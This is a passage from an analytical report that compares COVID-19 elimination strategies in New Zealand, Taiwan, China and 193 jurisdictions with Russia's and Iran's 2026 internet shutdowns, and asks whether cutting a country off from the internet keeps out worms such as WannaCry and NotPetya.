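As a simplified example, suppose an older group makes up 15% of the population and 80% of deaths, and the death rate at each age stays the same. While the older and younger groups both grow by 2% a year, deaths also rise by 2% a year and deaths per head stay flat. If migration then stops and only the older group keeps growing, the total population grows by about 0.3% a year, but expected deaths still rise by about 1.6%. A method that adjusts only for total population would predict a 0.3% rise in deaths and count the difference as excess. Over three years, ageing alone would create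 an apparent excess averaging about 2.6%.

The age-based method is more convincing, although it depends on accurate counts of very old people, as the 2025 revision showed. The economist considered adjusting for age but thought it unnecessary, because the overall death rate had hardly risen before 2020 even as the population aged. However, the steady arrival of young migrants had helped hold that rate down, and those arrivals stopped when the border closed.

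| Estimate | Period | Excess deaths | Per million people | Adjusts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plank and colleagues, original | 2020–23 | 1,040 | 204 | Age, sex and population |
| Plank and colleagues, revised | 2020–23 | 2,849 | About 560 | The same, with new census data |
| Kung and colleagues | 2020–22 | About 1,100 | 215 | Population, not age |
| Economist's critique | 2020–22 | About 4,000 | About 780 | Population, not age |

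Most wealthy countries had between 1,500 and 4,500 excess deaths per million in 2020–23. The comparison is rough because methods and periods differ, but even the economist's figure is about half the low end of that range. Many comparable countries had close to 10% more deaths than expected. The same excess in New Zealand would have meant about 14,000 deaths over the four years, about 11,000 more than the revised estimate. Elimination can't be credited with all of that difference, because a remote and thinly populated country might have done better than most under any strategy.

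### What elimination cost

Auckland, the largest city, had the heaviest restrictions. It spent more than six months in lockdown altogether, according to a ministers' statement in Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*. The Royal Commission found that the last lockdown, in late 2021, ran six days longer than the country's top health official had recommended, according to 1News's *Final Covid verdict* (2026). The commission had earlier reported significant effects on Aucklanders' mental health, according to the NZ Herald.

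The border controls also made it hard for citizens abroad to return. The quarantine hotels could hold about 4,000 returnees at a time, and many more wanted to come home. In April 2021 the government also temporarily halted travel from India, where infections were surging. Grout and colleagues ranked limits on travel from badly affected countries among their top priorities, but citizens kept out by these limits still had a legal right to enter. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the system for allocating rooms had unjustifiably limited that right for some citizens.

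The government also borrowed heavily. Its COVID-19 fund came to NZ$60 billion, spread over more than 800 programmes. In the New Zealand Government's *Government responses to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026), the health minister blames the previous government for higher debt and living costs. The document also reports the Royal Commission's finding that more than half of the money went to things not directly related to the pandemic. If so, the total is a poor measure of what elimination cost. Countries that let the virus spread also borrowed to support workers and businesses, so the strategy's economic effect is easier to judge from comparisons such as Boyd and colleagues' study of 193 jurisdictions.

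The loss of trust may matter most in the next pandemic. The Royal Commission concluded in its first report that some vaccine requirements covered too many people and lasted too long, and that the resulting distrust might weaken the response to a future outbreak. New Zealand used these requirements as it moved away from elimination, and countries that never attempted elimination had vaccine mandates too. But a country that wants to eliminate a disease depends more than most on public cooperation, because it may need another lockdown whenever the disease gets past its border.

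### The Royal Commission's verdicts

The Royal Commission's first report, published in November 2024, made 39 recommendations and found that elimination, together with vaccination, had been fundamental to the success of the response. Tony Blakely, the epidemiologist who chaired the commission for that report, had co-written a 2020 article arguing that elimination might be the best strategy for COVID-19, so he was not a neutral judge of it. Three different commissioners wrote the second report, which the government released in March 2026. They agreed overall, concluding that the strategy had saved many lives and that New Zealand had done well.

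The inquiry was more critical of how elimination ended. Its main complaint, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026), was that officials should have begun preparing a suppression strategy much earlier in 2021. They had no developed plan for a new variant or an outbreak they could not contain, so when both came at once, the government had to design its next strategy during a lockdown.

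The second report's 24 recommendations include one that a future government present any elimination strategy as temporary from the start. Ministers could not have given an end date in March 2020 because nobody knew whether a vaccine would work. But they could have named the events that would end the strategy, such as widespread vaccination or a variant too transmissible to stamp out, and prepared for each. People might then have seen the move to suppression less as a defeat and accepted it more readily.

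In July 2026 the government accepted 21 of the two reports' 63 recommendations in full, 36 in principle and six in part. It declined to write a separate pandemic law and chose to review the existing Health Act. The epidemiologist Michael Baker welcomed most of the response in the Science Media Centre's *Govt responds to Covid inquiry* (2026), but criticised the government for not requiring public agencies to report every year on how well prepared they are. He and Michael Plank, who led the excess-death study, also objected to the government's rejection of the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations, the main global rules for preventing pandemics and responding to them quickly.

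## Taiwan, and the comparison across 193 jurisdictions

New Zealand needed a national lockdown to eliminate COVID-19. Taiwan never had one, although it has more than four times as many people and much closer links with China, where the pandemic began. It acted earlier, and it had institutions left over from its fight against SARS.

### Taiwan's early start

On 31 December 2019, China reported 27 cases of an unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan. The same day, Taiwanese officials began health checks on board flights from the city. In *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*, Lin, Braund and colleagues (2020) attribute much of this speed to the 2003 SARS outbreak, which caused 346 cases and 37 deaths in Taiwan. Airports still had the infrared thermometers that officials had installed during that outbreak. On 20 January 2020, the government activated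 a command centre to direct ministries, hospitals and local authorities. Taiwan confirmed its first case a day later, in a woman whom airport staff had sent straight to hospital.

Nearly everyone in Taiwan belongs to one public health insurance scheme, and doctors file their claims within 24 hours. In late January the insurer connected its records to the customs database. Within two days, according to *The Outcome and Implications of Public Precautionary Measures in Taiwan*, doctors could see whether a patient had recently been somewhere risky. In February officials also searched the records for people with unexplained respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza. They found 113 people and tested them for the new virus. One tested positive and died that evening. Investigators then found three infected relatives and traced the chain back to a traveller from China.

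From 19 March everyone entering Taiwan had to quarantine for 14 days, but many could do so at home. Officials phoned them every day and used mobile phone signals to detect anyone who left. The maximum fine was NT$1 million. Local governments delivered meals, and people in quarantine received about US$33 a day, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*.

*Seroprevalence Surveys for Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Antibody in Different Populations in Taiwan* records that arrivals fell from 2.26 million in January 2020 to 22,822 in April. This 99% cut alone would have delayed a virus that doubles every three days by about 20 days. Quarantine and contact tracing must account for most of the remaining delay.

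The government also banned exports of medical masks in January, requisitioned what local factories made and invested in expanding production. While masks were scarce, pharmacies rationed them using people's health insurance cards. Output eventually grew enough for Taiwan to give masks to other countries.

Daily life in Taiwan was close to normal from June 2020. *Taiwan ended third COVID-19 community outbreak as forecasted* (Wu and Nordling, 2024) counts only two isolated local cases in the 273 days between the first outbreak and the second. Tens of thousands of people went to a New Year's Eve concert in a baseball stadium. The economy grew in 2020, and by 10 May 2021 Taiwan had recorded only 12 COVID-19 deaths, according to Wu's *Taiwan Under the Pandemic*.

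### The outbreak of May 2021

By then the virus had got past the quarantine for aircrew. Wu and Nordling point to a cluster of infected China Airlines pilots, and to an airport hotel that broke the rules by putting quarantined crews and local guests in the same building. The virus then reached adult entertainment venues known as "tea houses" in Taipei's Wanhua district. TIME's *How a False Sense of Security, and a Little Secret Tea* and The Diplomat (2021) describe how many customers would not tell contact tracers that they had been there. Taiwan also tested relatively few people, which probably helped the outbreak grow unseen. In one week, total cases since the start of the pandemic rose from under 1,300 to more than 3,100.

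The government responded with restrictions just short of a lockdown. From 19 May people throughout Taiwan had to wear masks outside their homes, no more than five could meet indoors, and restaurants could sell only takeaway food. Customers entering shops and other businesses scanned a code that sent a text message, which contact tracers could use later. Officials expanded testing and tracing until they were handling about 25,000 suspected cases a day.

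According to *Do Weather Conditions Still Have an Impact on the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, recorded cases fell from 597 on 28 May to 30 on 12 July. That means they halved about every ten days. If about six days passed between one person's infection and the next, as in Taiwan's first outbreak, $R$ was roughly two thirds. At that rate of decline, going from 597 cases a day to fewer than one takes just over nine halvings, or about three months. Taiwan took 100 days to go from the peak to its first day without a local case, and had 14,311 local cases in all, according to Yang, Chang and colleagues (2023) in *The emergence and successful elimination of SARS-CoV-2 dominant strains*. An outbreak caught at ten cases a day would have taken about five weeks to clear at the same rate.

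Wu and Nordling credit contact tracing, testing and isolation for ending all three of Taiwan's outbreaks up to then. That is plausible for the two small ones, which Taiwan ended without closing much. In the third, Taiwan expanded tracing in the same weeks that it imposed new restrictions, so we can't tell from the fall in cases which mattered more. Taiwan avoided a lockdown but still suffered economically, with restaurant and catering revenue dropping by about 40% in June.

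The outbreak killed far more people than it would have in a vaccinated population. When it began, Taiwan had only about 700,000 doses for 23 million people (Medical Xpress, 2021), and its own vaccines were still in mid-stage trials. The government had ordered 20 million doses from abroad, but manufacturers were delivering late and global demand was high. By October Taiwan had recorded 846 deaths, according to *Experiences of foreign residents during COVID-19 pandemic in Taiwan*.

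Other governments made up much of the shortfall. Japan sent 1.24 million doses on 4 June, and 2.5 million arrived from the United States on 20 June, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S. Government Vaccine Donation Arrives in Taiwan* (2021). By mid-July Taiwan had received 8.92 million doses, of which Japan had donated 3.34 million, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. The two countries had given Taiwan nearly two thirds of its supply. Taiwan could expand its mask production in an emergency, but even with its own vaccine industry it depended on friendly governments for the vaccines it needed to reopen.

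### Leaving elimination

Taiwan returned to zero local cases and had a second chance to prepare. By spring 2022, about 79% of people had received two vaccine doses and 58% had received three. The government began relaxing its rules in March and April, just as Omicron was spreading.

*Assessing Excess Mortality of Baby Boomers from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows how suddenly deaths rose in Taiwan. Deaths were 3% below expected in 2020, 2% above in 2021 and normal from January to April 2022. They were then 18% above expected in May and 43% above in June. About 30% of the excess deaths in those two months had causes other than COVID-19, which the study attributes partly to a shortage of healthcare staff. Too many of the oldest people were also still unvaccinated.

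By the end of 2022, Taiwan had recorded 65.8 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 61.5 in South Korea and 45.0 in Japan, according to *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues, 2024). The paper criticises Taiwan's government for easing restrictions without a clear transition plan, much as the Royal Commission criticised New Zealand's. The death rates also raise doubts about elimination as a strategy, because South Korea and Japan had let the virus circulate at low levels and their rates were no higher. Taiwan's main advantage over them was more than a year of nearly normal life.

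### Comparing 193 jurisdictions

Taiwan and New Zealand are only two cases, and each had advantages that other countries lack. Boyd and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in 193 sovereign jurisdictions, using estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Global Burden of Disease study. They adjusted the estimates for age, since older populations would have had more deaths under any policy.

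Boyd and colleagues identified five jurisdictions with an explicit strategy of exclusion or elimination: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Earlier studies had also counted Iceland, Japan or South Korea, but Boyd and colleagues judged that these three had pursued suppression or mitigation. They separately counted the days each jurisdiction spent at the top level of an Oxford University border index, which is a ban on arrivals from all regions or a total border closure.

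| Group | Jurisdictions | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit exclusion or elimination | 5 | −2.1 |
| All others | 188 | 166.5 |
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| Non-islands | 145 | 194.3 |
| High-income region | 35 | 27.8 |

The gap between −2.1 and 166.5 greatly overstates what elimination achieved, because the 188 other jurisdictions include many poor countries, and sub-Saharan Africa averaged 311.7. Four of the five elimination jurisdictions are rich, so the high-income group is a fairer comparison. Excluding Australia, New Zealand and Singapore from that group raises its average to about 31. The gap is then about 33 deaths per 100,000, or roughly 1,650 deaths in a country of five million, which is still a large benefit but about a fifth of the original gap.

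A narrower study compared the six island members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Australia and New Zealand had the lowest excess mortality of the six, according to the Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC).

Some jurisdictions got a good result without an explicit elimination strategy. Seven had fewer deaths than expected over the two years: Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Iceland, Japan, Mongolia, New Zealand and Taiwan. All seven used some form of quarantine, but only New Zealand and Taiwan were among the five jurisdictions with an explicit elimination strategy.

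### Do closed borders explain the difference?

Among islands that fully closed their borders at some point, those that stayed closed longer had fewer excess deaths. The correlation was strong (−0.62) and held after Boyd and colleagues adjusted for GDP per person. In their model, each extra day of closure is associated with a fall of 0.006 in the cube root of excess deaths per 100,000. For an island with 125 excess deaths per 100,000, another 100 days of closure corresponds to a fall to about 85. On non-islands the correlation was only −0.13 and could easily be due to chance.

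The extra days may not have caused all of this benefit. Low mortality could also have led to long closures, because an island that has kept the virus out has more reason to stay closed than one with a large epidemic. In addition, the six jurisdictions in Oceania with the longest closures all have excess mortality of exactly 0.0. Real death counts in small countries vary from year to year, so those values are probably assumptions in the Global Burden of Disease model. If so, they strengthen the correlation without being independent evidence for it.

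Corruption is another possible explanation. Boyd and colleagues had corruption data for only 19 islands. Among these, the effect of each day of closure was 0.004, and it fell to 0.002 and lost statistical significance once they controlled for corruption. Less corrupt governments may run quarantine, testing and hospitals better. With only 19 islands, though, a model can hardly separate the effects of good government and long closures, because the same places tend to have both.

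The border index is a poor measure of how many infected travellers got through. Jurisdictions that never fully closed their borders had lower average mortality than those that did (78.8 per 100,000 compared with more than 165), but many of them were wealthy Western European countries with good hospitals. China and Singapore also never reached the top level, because the index counts bans on entry but not quarantine.

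Mongolia is an exception to the rule about islands. It is landlocked between Russia and China, yet it had fewer deaths than expected in 2020–21. Its government tightened border controls in January 2020, closed the border fully for 406 days from March, and quarantined arrivals in official facilities. In July 2021 it began admitting people with a negative test and proof of vaccination. Mongolia is also very thinly populated and has few busy crossings, so a country in the middle of Europe could not easily do the same. But Mongolia's experience suggests that control over entry matters more than being surrounded by water.

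Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth. This result is weaker than it sounds because of how they measured growth, as the change in a five-year geometric mean of GDP per person. If each mean covers the five years up to the year in question, the two means share four years, which cancel out:

$$\ln\frac{G_{2020}}{G_{2019}}=\frac{1}{5}\ln\frac{Y_{2020}}{Y_{2015}}$$

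$G$ is the five-year mean and $Y$ is GDP per person in a single year. The figure for 2020 is therefore the average annual growth since 2015, and a 5% fall in 2020 lowers it by only about one percentage point. That would explain why the average country in the study seems to have grown during a worldwide recession. Such a measure could easily miss a moderate economic cost or benefit.

Michael Baker and Nick Wilson, who co-wrote the study, had argued for elimination in a 2020 article with Tony Blakely, but they published the results that weaken their case, including those on corruption. The most important limitation is the period they chose, which stops at the end of 2021, before Omicron spread widely and before Taiwan, New Zealand and China had reopened.

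### China's exit from zero-COVID

China kept its elimination policy, known as zero-COVID, for almost three years. By late 2022 Omicron was spreading despite large lockdowns and mass testing. The government eased the rules slightly on 11 November and dropped most of them on 7 December. About 90% of the population caught the virus within weeks, according to surveillance data in Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*.

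Officials confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals. The four national studies that Fung and colleagues reviewed estimate between 0.71 and 1.87 million excess deaths. The researchers behind these studies had no access to national death records, so they relied on a household survey, obituaries or internet searches for funeral-related words. Much of the disagreement is about how many deaths to expect, as it was in New Zealand. But two studies with official death records from parts of Shanghai found about two and a half times the expected number of deaths. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, instead used a model of infections to estimate 1.41 million COVID-19 deaths.

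China had only partly met the fifth condition. It had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but with domestic vaccines that protected less well against Omicron. Even before Omicron, two doses of one of these vaccines had prevented only about 55% of deaths among people over 80. The government approved foreign mRNA vaccines, the type New Zealand used, only for expatriates. In May 2022, seven months before China reopened, researchers projected 1.55 million deaths if the virus spread freely and recommended ways to reopen more safely.

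Hong Kong, which had its own border controls, had shown the danger early in 2022. *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality before and after the Omicron outbreak* reports that deaths there peaked at 169% above normal, compared with 34% in Singapore and 44% in Taiwan. The study links Hong Kong's toll partly to low vaccination among older people. Singapore had begun vaccinating people in January 2021 and easing its restrictions that August.

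China's years of zero-COVID still saved many lives. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that deaths from January 2020 to November 2022 were 1.48 million below normal, and that the exit cancelled about half of that gain. If the exit actually killed 1.87 million people, it cancelled the whole gain. Both comparisons are with a world without the pandemic. An uncontrolled epidemic in 2020, before anyone had a vaccine, would probably have killed far more people than the exit did.

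### Ranking islands as refuges

Shortly before COVID-19, Boyd and Wilson, who also co-wrote the 193-jurisdiction study, tried to predict which countries could best survive a much worse pandemic. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020) scored 20 island states from 0 to 1 on their population, location, resources, politics and society. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64, as ScienceAlert reported. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) revised the index, combining 14 global indices and also considering how islands had done early in COVID-19. The top three stayed in the same order, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58.

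The index rates how well a country could preserve an advanced technological society if the rest of the world collapsed, so it counts natural resources as well as remoteness. A score of 0.71 therefore does not mean a 71% chance of keeping a disease out. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that the first version did not consider how fast a government could close its border.

Australia and New Zealand, the top two choices, both eliminated COVID-19 for long periods, which supports their selection. Iceland also had fewer deaths than expected in 2020–21, but it never really closed to tourists from the European Union and so didn't act as a refuge. The ranking excluded Taiwan because it covered only states that the United Nations recognises, and Mongolia because it covered only islands.

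The pandemic barely tested the self-sufficiency that the index rewards. Cargo ships kept arriving in Australia and New Zealand, and both countries could wait for vaccines because factories elsewhere were still working. In the catastrophes Boyd and Wilson considered, those factories might close permanently.

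## Cutting a national network off from the global internet

A government can block nearly all the data that crosses its border. In 2026 Iran cut most of its people off from the global internet for almost three months, and Russia tried a milder version in Moscow. These shutdowns are good evidence about whether a government can cut off its network and how much that costs, but weaker evidence about whether doing so keeps attackers out, because both governments seem to have cared more about controlling their own citizens.

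### How a government cuts the connection

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that pass traffic to one another. A country's networks connect to the rest through international gateways, where domestic lines meet cables from abroad.

Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. If an operator withdraws these announcements, routers abroad no longer know where to send traffic for those addresses. Iran partly relied on this in November 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that the share of the country's address blocks visible from abroad fell from 85% to 55%. An operator can also leave the announcements in place and set the gateway to discard whatever arrives. Iran did this in 2026. At least 80% of its address blocks stayed announced throughout, so the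 country would have looked connected to anyone watching only the routing system.

A government can also interfere with the domain-name system, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Rodeheffer writes in *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* that in February 2026 Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, tested limiting access to YouTube by deleting it from the national name servers. A country that plans to disconnect needs its own name servers. Without them, people may lose access even to domestic websites, because their computers can't look up the addresses.

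Inspection equipment gives finer control by examining passing data and dropping whatever matches a rule, such as the name of a banned site. Many people get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere that hides which sites they are visiting. Disguising a VPN as ordinary traffic often works against a blacklist, which blocks only what the censor has listed. It works much less well against a whitelist, which allows only approved sites, because the VPN's server is not on the list.

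### Few gateways or many

Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A research institute runs a second, smaller gateway, mainly for universities, so the government can disconnect the country by giving orders to only a couple of organisations. In January 2026 the number of devices visible from abroad fell by between 94% and 99% on state, commercial and mobile networks, which suggests a single decision carried out at the gateway.

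Zair-Bek (2026) notes in *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* that Russia has thousands of independent operators and dozens of exchange points where they swap traffic. Its 2019 "sovereign internet" law is meant to make up for the lack of a single point of control by requiring every internet provider to install inspection boxes that filter traffic to the regulator's rules. One order can then reach every network, but only if thousands of installations work as intended. If there were 3,000 operators and the boxes failed at 1% of them, 30 networks would stay open. A censor could accept that, since almost everyone else would be cut off, but a computer worm needs only one open network to get in.

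China filters its international traffic without disconnecting. Its "Great Firewall" examines data on the links that a few state-owned carriers run to the outside world. It returns false addresses for banned sites and breaks connections that contain banned names. Most foreign sites that are not on the blacklist remain reachable, so companies can keep trading with the rest of the world. But because the network stays connected, some banned traffic still gets through. Zair-Bek notes that VPNs still work in China despite the enormous sums it spends on filtering, and thinks that only Turkmenistan has achieved full isolation, by effectively destroying its own internet.

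### Russia's tests and the Moscow blackouts

Russia has rehearsed disconnection several times. In the summer of 2021, its main operators took part in a month of tests that reportedly included cutting the country's links abroad. Another test, in July 2023, lasted a few hours at night. Outside experts judged the early trials unsuccessful and shorter than planned, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024).

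In December 2024 Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, tested cutting off part of the country from the global internet. Dagestan, in the North Caucasus, lost much of its internet for nearly 24 hours, and the test also affected Chechnya and Ingushetia. Users could not open YouTube, Google, WhatsApp or Telegram, even through VPNs. The regulator said it wanted to know whether key foreign and domestic services would keep working if someone abroad interfered with the network. Some services of the Russian internet company Yandex also failed, so the test went badly by that standard. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suspected that the government wanted to be able to cut off messaging apps in the three regions, which have Muslim majorities and a recent history of unrest.

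Since 1 March 2026, new rules have allowed Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, to reroute and manage all national traffic during a cyberattack or other crisis. A committee from the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the FSB, the domestic security service, decides whether to use this power. Members of parliament denied any plan to leave the global internet, though one said a temporary disconnection was possible if foreigners interfered in the September 2026 elections.

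Within days of the rules taking effect, mobile internet outages began in central Moscow and lasted nearly three weeks. Card terminals stopped working, couriers and taxi drivers couldn't use their apps, and some residents went back to pagers and paper maps, as Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) describes. A whitelist kept the public services portal, the railway's website and some other state-approved services available. Fixed lines mostly kept working, but mobile networks carry 50–70% of Russia's data, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026).

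Officials said the blackouts protected the city from Ukrainian drones, which can use mobile networks for guidance. The threat is real, and regions near the border had already had similar cuts for months. But OSW regards the security argument largely as a pretext for controlling what Russians read and how they organise. It also raises the possibility that Russia wants fewer links abroad so that retaliation would do less damage if it escalated against NATO. If so, this would be one of the few cases of a government isolating its network for defence.

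The whitelist has run into practical limits. An approved site may share a range of addresses with a VPN server, and a filter that admits the whole range lets both through. In August 2026 the digital ministry therefore told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate ranges, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). By November the list had more than 900 services, and the minister said it had almost reached the maximum that operators' equipment could handle, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). The list may cover most of what people do on their phones in a day, but it leaves out the accounting systems, suppliers' websites and specialist software that hundreds of thousands of smaller companies use. Many people went online less, and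 CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) reports that mobile traffic fell in the first half of 2026, by 40% in some regions.

### Iran's shutdowns of 2026

Iran has had more practice than any other large country at cutting its network off from the global internet. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how the country's methods have changed since 2019.

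| Shutdown | Length | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrew many routes; cut mobile and fixed lines |
| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Cut mobile networks at night, for about 100 hours in all |
| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtered traffic at the gateway, reducing it by about 90% |
| January 2026 | 10 to 17 days | Discarded nearly all traffic; at first cut the domestic network too |
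| February–May 2026 | 87 days | Discarded nearly all traffic; kept the domestic network running |

The January shutdown began on the 8th, during mass protests that the government crushed by force, killing thousands of people. Traffic fell almost to zero in a little over two hours. At first the authorities also cut landlines, the domestic network and even the special SIM cards that give favoured users unfiltered access. These measures would have done little against foreign hackers, but they made it very hard for protesters to organise. Access returned briefly and partially on 18 January, then for longer on the 25th, so the length of the shutdown depends on which date is counted as its end. When the connection returned, only approved services worked normally, and traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level.

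On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within hours the government cut the country off again. Connectivity fell to about 4% of normal that day and about 1% the next. Using daily scans of the internet, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found a similar drop, from about 935,000 visible Iranian devices before the January shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March. Even 1% is probably too high, because some of the devices still visible weren't behind the barrier. ArvanCloud, an Iranian company that delivers websites through servers in many countries, stayed visible because about 98% of the routes to it never entered Iran.

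After the connection returned, the same scans misleadingly appeared to show 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before the shutdowns, because equipment at the gateway was forging replies from about three million addresses, including some that no device can have. Two days after the government lifted the restrictions on 26 May, monitoring companies put connectivity at about 86% of normal but traffic at 40%, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

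### Life on the national intranet

During the war Iranians could still use the National Information Network, a domestic system the state has been building for nearly 20 years. It has its own data centres and apps, and the government requires popular Iranian services to keep their data there. Government websites and essential services stayed up, as did messaging apps such as Bale, which also offers banking. Soroush Plus, a state-owned substitute for Telegram and WhatsApp, gained more than nine million users in two months, according to ThePrint's *Iran's 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026).

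Accounts differ on how well this worked. A prominent supporter of the government wrote that banking, video streaming, research and ride-hailing apps were running. ASL19's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) calls this propaganda and lists services most people had lost, including Google Search, Wikipedia, Microsoft and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ASL19 campaigns against censorship, so it isn't neutral either, but users also complained of poor service. It seems plausible that the network handled routine local tasks but failed at anything that depended on the wider web. Iran's attempts to build its own search engine, for example, have not succeeded.

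Keeping services inside the country also exposes them to whatever happens there. One Tehran clothing company's website went offline for several days because an airstrike damaged the data centre that hosted it. A copy on a server abroad would have survived the strike, but customers in Iran couldn't have reached it.

Senior officials still had SIM cards that reached the global internet, and a government spokesperson said the state was giving connections to "those who can better deliver the message". Under pressure from businesses, the government then began selling restricted access to approved companies and professionals, for up to about $100 per SIM card. Other people turned to a black market. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten users and business owners in Iran and found that sellers charged 40 to 50 times the pre-war price for a gigabyte. Terminals for Starlink, an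 American satellite service, sold for as much as $2,000, nearly four times their price in neighbouring countries.

A satellite terminal bypasses the gateway. In September 2026 a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off the country's electricity to stop people getting online in a crisis. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) interprets the remark mainly as an attempt to scare off buyers, and notes that terminals with batteries or generators might keep working anyway. But he was right that closing the gateway would not be enough, because a government can close only the links it controls.

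### What the shutdowns cost

A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at $30–40 million a day, with indirect losses likely twice as high. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access worldwide, put the total at more than $2.6 billion after some 70 days, or about $37 million a day. An Iranian financial newspaper estimated almost $2.5 billion. The three figures are close, but they may not be independent. Nobody can cleanly separate the cost of the shutdown from that of the airstrikes and the American blockade of Iranian ports. The communications minister said about ten million people had jobs that depended on internet access.

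Moscow's shutdown cost more per resident than Iran's, even though Moscow lost only mobile internet, and only in part of the city. Chatham House and OSW both put the losses at about one billion roubles, or $12.5 million, a day. Moscow has roughly 14 million people, so that is about 90 cents per resident per day, compared with about 40 cents in Iran. This crude comparison suggests that a rich country with a highly digital economy would pay much more per person for an Iranian-style shutdown than Iran did. A government facing those costs would probably hesitate to disconnect at the first report of a new worm, when disconnecting would help most.

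### Whether isolation keeps attacks out

Isolation does have advantages as a defence. An attacker abroad has fewer ways in. Malicious software already inside can't receive new commands or send stolen data out, and a worm spreading elsewhere takes longer to arrive. Iran said it imposed the June 2025 shutdown, during its earlier war with Israel, to deter Israeli cyberattacks.

The delay may be very short, though. The Slammer worm of 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so even a barrier that stopped 99.9% of its attempts to enter would have delayed it by less than a minute and a half. A government would also have to close the border in time. Iran took about two hours to cut its traffic in January 2026, and a worm doubling every ten minutes would have grown more than a thousandfold in that time.

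WannaCry, one of the two most damaging worms of 2017, spread in countries that filtered their internet traffic but stayed connected. The worm, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. In Russia it infected about 1,000 computers at the interior ministry. China's Great Firewall did not keep it out. A Chinese security company counted nearly 30,000 affected institutions, and some petrol stations could take only cash. A filter built to recognise banned websites does not stop file-sharing requests unless it has a rule for them. Chinese security researchers said that many internet providers had already blocked these requests on home connections because of earlier worms, but the universities' network had not. They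 thought this was why so many universities were infected, although the network's operator disputed how badly it had been affected.

WannaCry also had a feature that made isolation dangerous. Before locking a computer's files, the worm tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A British researcher registered that address on the first day, which halted most of the damage. On an offline computer, the worm couldn't reach the address, so it carried on. A country that had disconnected after the first infections would have lost this protection unless its network operators had quickly set up their own copy of the address.

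The attackers who released the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017 hid it in an update to accounting software that most companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. It then spread through corporate networks, partly by using passwords stolen from infected computers, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military, yet the Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims. China seems to have suffered little, probably because few of its companies had links to Ukrainian offices. Once running, NotPetya needed no instructions from outside, so cutting a country off afterwards would have protected only the networks it had not yet reached.

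Isolation does even less against an attacker who has already broken in. According to OODA Loop's *Pulling the Plug*, by the time Iran disconnected on 28 February, its enemies had already broken into mobile networks and traffic cameras and used them to choose targets. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said US Cyber Command had helped disrupt Iranian communications at the start of the attack. Uren and OODA Loop both think such operations have most of their effect in the opening hours of a war, so the shutdown came after the most damaging attacks. It may still have hindered less skilled attackers and cut off some of the spying.

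Iranian state media also alleged that routers from Cisco and other foreign makers had failed during the strikes while the country was disconnected. Tom's Hardware's *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes* and TechSpot's *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers* describe the theories, which include hidden code set to run at a fixed time. The allegation is unproven, Iran has an obvious interest in making it, and bomb damage and power cuts can also make routers fail. But timed code is technically feasible, and closing a gateway would not stop it.

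Disconnecting a country from the global internet also stops its defenders from downloading patches, receiving warnings about new attacks and getting remote help from foreign specialists. An island that closes its border to a virus can still fly in vaccines, but a country that cuts off its network blocks patches along with attacks. This makes reconnecting risky. After three months, the country's computers still have every flaw that the rest of the world has fixed in the meantime, and there are more of these now that AI finds flaws so quickly. A government could let updates through, but the NotPetya malware arrived in an update, so the government would need to test each one on a separate network before releasing it. Testing takes skilled people and leaves known flaws open while they work.

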